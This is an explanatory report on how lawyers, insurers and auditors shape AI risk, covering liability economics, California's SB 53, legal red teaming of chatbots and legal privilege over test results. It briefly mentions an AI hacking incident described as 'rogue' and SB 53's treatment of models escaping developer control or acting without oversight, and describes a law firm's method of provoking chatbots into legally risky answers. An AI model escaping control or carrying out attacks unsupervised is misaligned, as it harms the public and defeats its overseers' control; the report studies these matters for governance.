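# Lawyers, insurers and auditors as informal governors of AI risk

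## What are these channels, and how much AI law exists beside them?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) answer to governments for some of the risks they create, and to private parties for many others. Lawyers advise them on what they could owe if something goes wrong. Insurers decide whether to cover that loss, and auditors give outsiders an opinion on whether a company's controls meet a standard. A company often cannot sign a contract, raise money or win a large customer without them. A gatekeeper is a private party that can withhold advice, insurance or approval that a company needs.

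### One decision at an imagined company

Suppose a trucking company wants an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) to quote prices, take bookings and reroute trucks, some of which carry industrial chemicals. The company is a deployer because it uses an AI system that somebody else built. The builder is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

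The company's lawyer sees the plan first. She finds that the developer's contract caps what the developer will pay if the agent makes a mistake, which leaves most of any loss with the trucking company. She can advise management not to sign. More likely, she asks that a person confirm every large quote and that the agent not handle chemical loads. Or she adds a disclaimer to the booking page and the agent goes live as planned.

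A few weeks later the company renews its liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, up to a maximum called the policy limit. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter may raise the price, insist on a human check, or refuse to cover losses that the agent causes, in which case the directors may drop the project. If the application form has no question about AI, she will probably renew the policy without learning that the agent exists.

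Then a big customer asks for an outside audit before it will ship with the company. The auditor sells assurance, a reasoned opinion on whether a system or a company meets stated criteria. An auditor who finds that nobody reviews the agent's routes can withhold a clean opinion until somebody does. But the criteria determine what the auditor checks. If they cover only the security of customer data, the auditor can honestly approve a company whose agent sends solvents past a school.

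Nobody in this story examined the AI model itself. The frontier developer had decided months earlier, with its own gatekeepers, how to train it and which dangerous abilities to test for.

### What a gatekeeper can withhold, and what it can lose

The theory grew out of corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman, a Harvard law professor, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct if they were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have prevented it. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients defraud investors. Under what he called gatekeeper liability, the law makes these parties pay if they keep cooperating with a wrongdoer, and so enlists them as unofficial police.

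AI fits this picture only loosely, because releasing a risky model may be lawful and an insurer that covers one commits no wrong. The gatekeepers here act mostly from self-interest, a motive also recognized in the literature. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes banks that watch borrowers for illegal activity because it could damage their collateral, and insurers that watch policyholders because lawbreaking could trigger a payout.

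Whatever their motive, gatekeepers get their power from the threat to withhold services. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a later survey of the field, compares this with an employer's threat to fire. How well the threat works depends partly on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise relative to the client's. If the misconduct is deliberate, it also depends on how easily the client can find a more willing gatekeeper. If three underwriters turn the trucking company down and a fourth accepts it, the company has lost some time and may pay a higher premium.

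The lawyer looks weakest on this test, since a client can ignore advice or seek a second opinion. An insurer's refusal has more force when a contract, lender or statute requires the company to carry insurance. A rich frontier developer with no such requirement can go without it, and will usually know far more about its own model than any outsider it hires. Gatekeepers therefore probably have more power over the trucking company than over the developer.

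A gatekeeper also needs a reason to say no. Insurers have one because they pay the claims, while auditors and lawyers mainly risk damaging their reputations and being sued. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee calls them "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their reputations on information that investors cannot easily check. In theory, an auditor with hundreds of clients would never risk its reputation for one client's fee.

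Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, is the standard counterexample. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that during the 1990s the expected liability cost of going along with a client's misbehavior fell while the expected benefit rose. Earnings manipulation then increased, and more companies had to correct their published accounts. Coffee considers Enron itself too peculiar to prove a general failure. His argument about incentives is stronger, and it applies to any auditor whose client chooses and pays it. The problem can be worse for an individual partner, whose income may depend on one client even if the firm's does not.

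In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) concluded that gatekeepers should behave more like insurers, with their own money behind what they approve. But insurers need customers too. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect brokers and clients to press insurers for light, unintrusive checks of AI risk by threatening to take their business to a competitor. Both academics doubt that insurance can do much for AI safety.

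### Liability and insurance in brief

Much of the influence of all three channels comes from the risk that a company will have to pay damages. Courts decide who pays under one of two main rules. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was.

Strict liability makes the trucking company pay for every chemical spill, including the unavoidable ones, so it has a reason to haul fewer chemicals as well as to drive carefully. Negligence doesn't give it that reason to haul less, because a careful company owes nothing for the spills that still happen. But strict liability has a drawback, which Kraakman takes from work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. A firm that looks for misconduct among its staff can prevent some of it, but it also produces evidence against itself, so it may decide to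 look less. An AI company faces a similar temptation to run fewer evaluations, the technical tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

Either rule deters a company fully only if it could pay the damages a court might order. A company that could not is called judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. For example, a hypothetical developer worth $20 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $20 million, because it cannot lose more than it has.

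Suppose this developer could install a safeguard that costs $15 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. Society would gain $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer would gain $10 million, less than the safeguard costs, so it would decline. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, installing it would end the developer's liability. That would save the developer $20 million, so it would install the safeguard. Kraakman reports that the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this argument for negligence about employees with few assets. The argument depends on courts knowing which safeguards are reasonable. Schwarcz and Wolff find that, for many AI systems, there is little agreement on what works beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

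Insurance changes these incentives again, because policyholders may take less care once someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by charging riskier clients more, setting conditions on cover, and requiring deductibles, the first part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself. Researchers disagree about whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard. An insurer whose policy limit is $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason of its own to care about the difference.

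Much also depends on whether the injured party is a customer, because customers can bargain over their contracts. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their legal losses, to keep up sales. People who aren't customers get no such offer. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, which sued Google for $110 million after an AI-generated search summary allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The installer put its lost sales for 2024 at $24 million. Its complaint was about what Google's AI showed other people, so no customer contract with Google could have priced that harm in advance.

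Tomei, Jain and Franklin favor using insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to govern AI, though they do not think markets can do it alone. They describe a company's view of an AI investment with a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of the investment, E(X) its expected return, σ(X) how widely the return might vary, and λ how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. Good insurance or a credible audit lowers the uncertainty and makes the investment more attractive. But E(X) is the company's private return, which, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm to others unless somebody explicitly includes it. So gatekeepers could speed up the use of AI by making it safer for the buyer, while doing little for the people who live along the truck route. Liability to strangers brings harm to those people into the company's calculation.

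### The law as of late 2026

Some laws govern AI, and the most relevant American one is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year.

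The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risk.

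The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The cap applies to breaches of the act's duties, such as failing to file a report, making a misleading statement or breaking a promise in the framework. It does not limit what victims can claim, because the act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

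SB 53 sets no safety standard and leaves each company to write its own framework. A vaguely worded framework is harder to violate, so the company's lawyers have a good deal of influence over what the law demands in practice. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have given auditors a formal role by requiring an annual independent audit from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, not whether the protocol was any good. Lawmakers chose the late start to give AI auditing time to grow from what the Assembly privacy committee's earlier analysis of *SB 53* called a "nascent industry". The legislature had dropped the audit by September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's final analysis, *SB 53* (2025),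 lists this among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

In another of those concessions, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, regards this as a mistake. The incident seems to have been excluded because the act counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

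*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts New York and Illinois as the second and third states to enact frontier AI laws, after California. Like California's, their laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California, Colorado, Texas and Utah had already passed consumer AI laws by October 2025, according to *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. California is considering audits again. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development but has not yet become law.

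No comparable federal statute exists. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the federal government as still grappling with the same questions in November 2026. One of the report's writers has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the duties it imposes without replacing them.

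Europe has more AI law. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The act imposes obligations and fines but does little to help injured people win compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It later withdrew the proposal, and in 2025 the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision. Riedenstein, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis think tank, sees the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat that includes the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's late-2025 proposal to simplify EU technology rules. Victims in Europe still depend on general product liability rules and national law.

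### What counts as catastrophic

From here on, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or many billions of dollars, up to human extinction. SB 53's lower threshold is a useful reference point. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

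Because the test counts only single incidents, a flaw that cost a million businesses $5,000 each in separate incidents would do $5 billion of damage without meeting it. The thresholds are also far below the worst possible harms. A large company could pay a $1 billion judgment and an insurer could cover part of it, so liability still gives both a reason to be careful. A pandemic that killed millions would bankrupt any company that a court held responsible, and no court would exist to impose liability after human extinction.

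## What do lawyers advise companies to do about AI risk?

SB 53 lets large frontier developers decide most of what they promise in their safety frameworks. Deployers often have even less guidance, because much of the law that applies to them, such as negligence and consumer protection, predates AI agents. Companies therefore usually ask a lawyer to guess what a court or regulator will expect.

Outside counsel work at law firms and advise many clients, so they learn how different companies handle the same problem, but they know only what each client shows them about its AI. In-house counsel are company employees who can hear about a product months before launch and may sit on the committee that approves it. Because they depend on one employer for their income, they would have to resign to stop working for a company that ignores their advice, while an outside firm can drop such a client and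 keep the rest of its business.

### From a client alert to a release checklist

Advice often starts with a client alert, a short free article in which a law firm explains a new law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, goes through SB 53 duty by duty and ends with a note that some jurisdictions may consider the alert advertising. Firms that publish alerts also sell compliance work, so they have a reason to make a new law sound demanding.

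The next step is to write a template or an internal policy. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to define "substantially modified" in their own policy, prepare report templates and add reporting to their model release checklist. An engineer who has given a model extra training may then look up the company's definition without ever reading the statute. Lawyers also help decide how much the public sees. The law firm ZwillGen expects legal teams to choose which material to redact as trade secrets, and warns them against redacting too much.

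Deployers deal with SB 53 through their contracts with AI vendors. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written for employers, advises them to start asking vendors about their compliance with the law. The trucking company's lawyer could also ask the developer to promise in the contract that it follows its own framework, or to raise the cap on what it pays for mistakes. A small customer will probably have to accept the standard terms.

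Before launch, a committee may have to approve the product. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) recommends a working committee that brings business and risk staff together early. Lawyers then check what the company tells the public. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) advise companies to put all AI-related statements, whether for regulators, investors or customers, through one shared review. All three are partners at Cooley, a law firm that could earn fees from such work.

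### Which harms the firms write about

The SB 53 alerts discussed here came from the top results of a single web search, and the DLA Piper and Cooley documents were chosen for their subjects. These few documents can't show how common any piece of advice is. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and five other Skadden lawyers (2025), is the most practical of the alerts and ends with a list of steps for developers.

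| Document | Written for | Harms it covers | Main advice | Where catastrophe comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumayama and colleagues | Frontier developers | SB 53's list of catastrophic harms | Check whether the law applies, draft a framework, set up incident reporting and an anonymous channel for staff, revise employment contracts | In the legal definition that the framework must address |
| Goodwin | Frontier developers | The same list | No separate advice beyond explaining the duties | In the same definition |
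| Pao and colleagues | AI companies that make public statements | Lawsuits and penalties over inconsistent statements | Use the same terms everywhere, look for words such as "all" and "fully", record the facts behind each claim | As an event that might cause a fall in the share price |
| DLA Piper | Companies that deploy or adapt AI models | Wrong medical or financial advice, privacy breaches, false product claims, offensive output | Test early and often, and budget for testing | Only in a passage on the EU's testing duty for models with "systemic risk" |

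The alerts for developers emphasize catastrophic harm because the California legislature wrote it into the statute. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) also lists catastrophic harm among its key points. But neither Skadden nor Goodwin suggests how a client should decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Skadden's lawyers advise developers to draft a framework that meets the statutory requirements, but a company could do this well or badly without breaking the law. The lawyers may give franker advice in private.

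A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, point out that if a catastrophic event later lowered the share price, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company had known its public statements were false. This gives directors a reason to read the summaries carefully, but it may also give the people who write them a reason to use mild language.

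### Legal red teaming

Some law firms now test AI systems as well as advising on them. DLA Piper, a global firm, sells a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its lawyers try to make a client's chatbot produce answers that could get the client sued or fined.

*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how lawyers can test an AI product for legal risks. They first work out which areas of law apply to the product and sort the risks into categories. For a shopping assistant these would include consumer protection and product liability, while a medical chatbot needs other categories and other specialists. The lawyers then write prompts meant to provoke a bad answer in each category. Blair and colleagues compare this to a deposition, the questioning of a witness before trial, because the lawyers ask the same thing in several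 ways and follow up on weak answers. They score each response from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical) and explain the score in writing.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a few lawyers can test only a small share of its possible answers. A second AI model generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. The firm trains a third model on the lawyers' scores and explanations to grade the answers. Lawyers check a sample of its grades and revise the scoring instructions when they disagree with a grade.

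The client receives the chatbot's riskiest responses, along with recommended fixes. It can then add guardrails (filters and instructions that restrict what the chatbot does) and have the firm test again. The findings might also help someone who sues the client, unless legal privilege protects them. This privilege lets a client keep communications with its lawyer out of court if they were made to obtain legal advice.

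By June 2025 DLA Piper had tested tools for Fortune 100 and Fortune 500 companies, including a virtual shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors. It checked them against laws on children's privacy and intellectual property, Food and Drug Administration rules and the ban on practicing medicine without a license, among other legal duties. Engineers often told the firm that a change had not affected the guardrails, and tests then showed that it had. Replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, could weaken the filtering of harmful content.

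DLA Piper reports that red teaming reduced unwanted outputs, but neither of its papers gives before-and-after figures, and both promote a service the firm sells. The method also finds only what the lawyers think to look for. If the trucking company hired the firm, the lawyers would surely test whether the agent quotes false prices. They would discover the solvents going past a school only if the test categories included the rules on hazardous cargo and the test covered what the agent does as well as what it writes.

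### When a safety promise becomes grounds for a claim

A company that publishes a safety promise can be held to it. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* made this point about the commitments leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as deception. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Kumayama and colleagues add in a footnote that a published framework may also fall under California's False Advertising Law.

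Investors can sue too. Pao and colleagues cite a count by Cornerstone Research of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023. Their main example is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to tell regulators what had happened, and the full account came out after California suspended its permit. In March 2025 a federal court let investors' key claims proceed, partly because Cruise's public statements did not match the regulatory record.

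The court also found that investors could sue over Cruise executives' use of the phrase "Level 4 autonomy" but not over "fully driverless". It reasoned that an engineering standard defines Level 4, so the court could check the claim against that definition, while a reasonable person would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

Pao and colleagues conclude that plain, nontechnical language is "the safer course" in public statements, and observe that courts often dismiss general talk about safety as puffery, meaning sales talk that nobody is supposed to rely on. This is sound advice for a defendant, but it discourages the statements that outsiders most need. A promise to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, according to a named test, would be easier to check, and therefore easier to sue over, than a promise to take biological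 risk seriously.

Vague wording does not always protect a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, according to Kelley Drye's article. Pao and colleagues also advise companies to document the facts behind any claim about AI before making it, which pushes them toward safety. A lawyer who asks for the test results behind the word "safe" may discover that nobody ran the tests. The company then has to run them or drop the claim, and dropping it is usually cheaper.

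### How company procedures become the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, studied what happens over decades when organizations decide for themselves what a vague law requires. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), she asked why a growing number of American employers had given non-union staff due process protections, such as grievance procedures, that neither the government nor a union had demanded. She argued that law changes companies through both direct commands and the climate it creates.

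Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) traces how employers' own procedures come to count as compliance with discrimination law. A legislature bans discrimination without spelling out what employers must do to avoid it. Lawyers and personnel managers warn employers about the legal risks and recommend procedures to reduce them. The procedures spread among companies, and managers come to understand the law in business terms, so they may treat a complaint about racism as a personality conflict. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers point to its procedures. Eventually judges accept the procedures as a sign of compliance without asking whether they work. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organizations it governs.

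The evidence for the last step is substantial. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere existence of a policy or procedure, which the paper calls deference. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who won in the same opinions. Deference rose from 20–30% of federal trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999, and from zero in the appeals courts before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

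For each procedure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, with other features of the case held constant. An even chance of winning would drop to about one in four. The drop was almost as large as when the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate. In one case, the employee was supposed under the employer's harassment policy to report first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

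Krieger and colleagues had only the judges' written opinions, so they can't tell whether deference changed judges' decisions or helped justify decisions they had already made. They doubt that it was only an excuse, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more, and it held in rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor. They also cite research showing that some procedures work. Agreements that set goals and timetables and held companies accountable to the government for them brought more women and minorities into management, while many diversity trainings did little.

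The early steps of Edelman's account fit AI well. The law is vague, law firms explain it, and companies set up frameworks and committees. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies the theory to AI and warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies publish policies that do not constrain them. California has gone further than the theory predicts in one respect. The employment statutes did not require employers to adopt any particular procedure, and judges took decades to treat procedures as compliance. SB 53 requires a framework from the start, and according to Goodwin's summary, the framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Anthropic had a safety policy by 2024, before the law existed. The legislature therefore seems to have built on company practice from the outset, whereas judges in employment law came to do so slowly.

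The later steps are unproven for AI. Edelman and her co-authors could sample from more than 50,000 federal opinions, whereas SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The Cruise court checked the company's statements against what had happened rather than deferring. Blair and colleagues report that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer after its chatbot misstated the discount for bereaved travelers, despite the airline's disclaimers and a link to the correct policy. The trucking company should therefore not rely heavily on the disclaimer on its booking page.

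In both cases, though, the error was obvious. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. It is also hard to observe whether a developer took reasonable care when it trained a model. If every large developer has a similar framework and a similar review board, a judge in a negligence case may well accept them as reasonable care.

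### Do lawyers make AI safer?

The best independent evidence is indirect because it concerns AI ethics staff rather than lawyers. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had within the previous three years. Most of their difficulties came from lacking authority over products. They made more progress when they could present a change as a response to regulation or as a matter of product quality. Legal risk got product teams' attention where ethical arguments often did not, and a company's lawyers can raise it with more authority than anyone else there.

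Counsel can also bring concerns to a company's leadership. SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous warnings every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. A safety researcher who loses an argument with a product manager may do better by reporting the problem through a channel that the company's lawyers have to run. In *California's SB 53*, Glassman advises in-house counsel to prepare for ongoing oversight and for disputes over transparency and whistleblowers.

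But Ahlawat and colleagues also found that concerns unrelated to compliance or product quality rarely got far. Product teams can also bypass the lawyers. DLA Piper's staff report that some business units deliberately bring in counsel late, hoping to "beg forgiveness rather than ask permission". By then, a lawyer who objects is asking the company to write off a finished product it has already paid for. DLA Piper benefits when companies hire lawyers earlier, but its account is plausible and unflattering to its own clients.

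Advice that lowers a company's legal exposure usually also makes its product safer. For example, having a person check every chemical route prevents both spills and lawsuits. But some measures would protect people without saving the company money, such as the safeguard that the hypothetical $20 billion developer would decline under strict liability. A lawyer's duty is to the client. She may still urge the developer to install the safeguard, as some lawyers would, but she would need a reason other than the client's legal exposure.

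## Does legal privilege hide what companies learn about their risks?

A lawyer who urges a client to test its AI also has to consider who might read the results. If the trucking company's agent later causes a chemical spill, the victims' lawyers can demand the company's internal documents through a process called discovery. A test report that warned about the agent's routes could be their best evidence. Under American law, the company has two ways to withhold such a report, and both usually depend on a lawyer's involvement.

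### What a lawyer's involvement changes

Attorney-client privilege protects a client's exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice only if they are confidential. It can extend to an expert whose help the lawyer needs, a principle that courts trace to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a tax lawyer. Work-product protection covers material that a lawyer, or someone working for the lawyer, prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get the equivalent. Showing a privileged communication to any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work product may lose its protection only if it reaches an adversary.

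Neither rule protects the underlying facts. Suppose the trucking company's engineers run the agent through 500 imaginary bookings, find that 12 routes take solvents past a school, and email this finding to the head of operations. The victims of a later spill could obtain that email.

Now suppose the company's outside lawyer hires a testing firm to run the same 500 bookings. In her engagement letter, she explains that she needs the results to advise on the rules for hazardous cargo. The testers report only to her, and she shows their report only to the two managers who have to act on it. A court might well treat the report as privileged. The victims could still get the agent's logs and question the managers under oath about the routes. But they would have to know what to ask, and they would not see the part of the report recommending a fix that the company never made.

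### How courts treated reports on cyberattacks

The best evidence of what legal privilege does in practice comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how a hacker got in. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. They did not interview companies' general counsel, and they acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it.

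After an attack, a company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer helps hire the investigators so that privilege might cover their work. If somebody sues, a judge has to decide whether the investigation served a legal purpose or a business one, though most serve both. The rulings that Schwarcz and colleagues discuss are hard to predict:

| Company and year of ruling | What it wanted to keep secret | Result | Main reasons |
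|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | An investigation run for its lawyers | Protected | A separate investigation served the business |
| Premera Blue Cross, 2019 | Technology audits from before the attack | Not protected | The audits were routine business, even though lawyers supervised them |
| Capital One, 2020 | A report by the security firm Mandiant | Not protected | Mandiant already worked for the company, and many employees received the report |
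| Clark Hill, 2021 | An investigator's report | Not protected | It gave security advice and went to IT staff and the FBI |
| Rutter's, 2021 | An investigator's report | Not protected | The investigators worked alongside IT staff and reported directly to the company |
| Marriott, 2021 | IBM's work after the attack | Protected | The lawyers needed IBM's help with regulators and expected lawsuits |

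The Capital One ruling alarmed lawyers most. After the theft of data on 100 million customers, the bank's law firm followed standard practice and had the security firm Mandiant investigate under its direction. The court still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant already worked for the bank, and many people received the report. These were some of the facts that counted against the bank, but they probably also made the report more useful.

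### What investigators stopped writing down

None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% of cases now had none. An investigator estimated that under 5% of cases had a formal report. Several lawyers were least willing to ask for a report when the client's security had been especially poor. The written record therefore overrepresents companies with better security and offers the least information about the worst failures.

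Lawyers also keep recommendations out of written reports. One lawyer said that when investigators have nine ideas for improving security, he tells them to leave the ideas out of the report, because the client might adopt three and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Many lawyers think it is enough to pass on such advice orally. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone, and one pointed out that he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without written recommendations, a company's IT staff also lack a document to show management when they ask for money.

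Insurers helped create this system. Many keep a panel of pre-approved law firms, and the emergency number on a cyber policy often connects the caller to one of them. An earlier study found that four law firms held most of the relationships with cyber insurers. Investigators rely on such firms for work, and one investigator called the lawyer "the most important client". Lawyers who got much of their business from insurers were particularly likely to insist on no written report.

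Yet the insurers who send clients to these lawyers almost never see written findings. A broker recalled lawyers who presented slides but refused to hand over copies or allow photographs. One underwriter who overhauled an insurer's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020 worked from personal understanding and "not from real data". Insurers accept this partly because they would also pay for any lawsuit, and partly because they fear losing customers. Lawyers were even more likely to refuse requests from outside auditors. Lawyers' advice can thus deprive insurers and auditors of information they need to do their jobs.

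Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers worry too much about lawsuits, since most cyberattacks never lead to one. They also suspect some specialist firms of protecting their own business. They did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more attacks later. Their claim that secrecy harms security is based on the judgment of the people they interviewed, though these included lawyers who criticized their own profession's habits.

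### The same advice for AI red teaming

Some lawyers advise companies to use legal privilege to keep AI test results confidential. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend that outside counsel run red-team tests or closely manage whoever does. The article identifies all three as staff of Luminos.Law, a law firm that could earn fees from such work. They advise companies to state the legal purpose in the engagement letter, link each finding to a possible legal problem and share the results with as few employees as possible. They write that the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing based on the tests, or only minimal, high-level material.

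They also suggest running two separate sets of tests, one for the business and one for the lawyers, modeled on Target's two investigations. Nobody in the cybersecurity study endorsed this as a way to protect confidentiality. Target ran two investigations because the payment card companies required their own, and lawyers considered the arrangement too expensive to copy.

When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming, and they offered "no guarantees". They also warned that tests of general performance are harder to protect when they aren't tied to a particular law. Many of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk may be of this kind, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

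The catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires may be no easier to keep secret. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work does not become privileged just because a law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. If courts treat AI tests as they treated Premera's audits, routine tests before a release will usually be open to discovery. Privilege would then hide more of what a company learns after an incident, once it expects a lawsuit, than of what it learns before one.

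The summaries that developers must publish are also hard to reconcile with the advice to disclose as little as possible. Eichen and colleagues caution that publishing even a summary can make a company lose its privilege over the documents behind it. A cautious developer might respond by keeping the official assessment bland and discussing worrying results only with counsel. This is a guess based on incentives, and outsiders would find it hard to get good evidence for it.

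### What the Heppner ruling adds

In a related case in February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot (Rakoff 2026, *United States v. Heppner*). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had learned that he was a target of the investigation and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

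Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to the authorities. Heppner had also acted without instruction from his lawyers, and giving them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. If he typed in anything confidential from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege over that too.

*Heppner* is one trial judge's decision about a man who used a public chatbot, Claude, on his own initiative. Judge Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*, if a lawyer had directed its use. In *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), Venable, a law firm that can sell advice on the subject, expects that courts may treat a company's AI tools differently if a lawyer directs their use and the vendor promises confidentiality.

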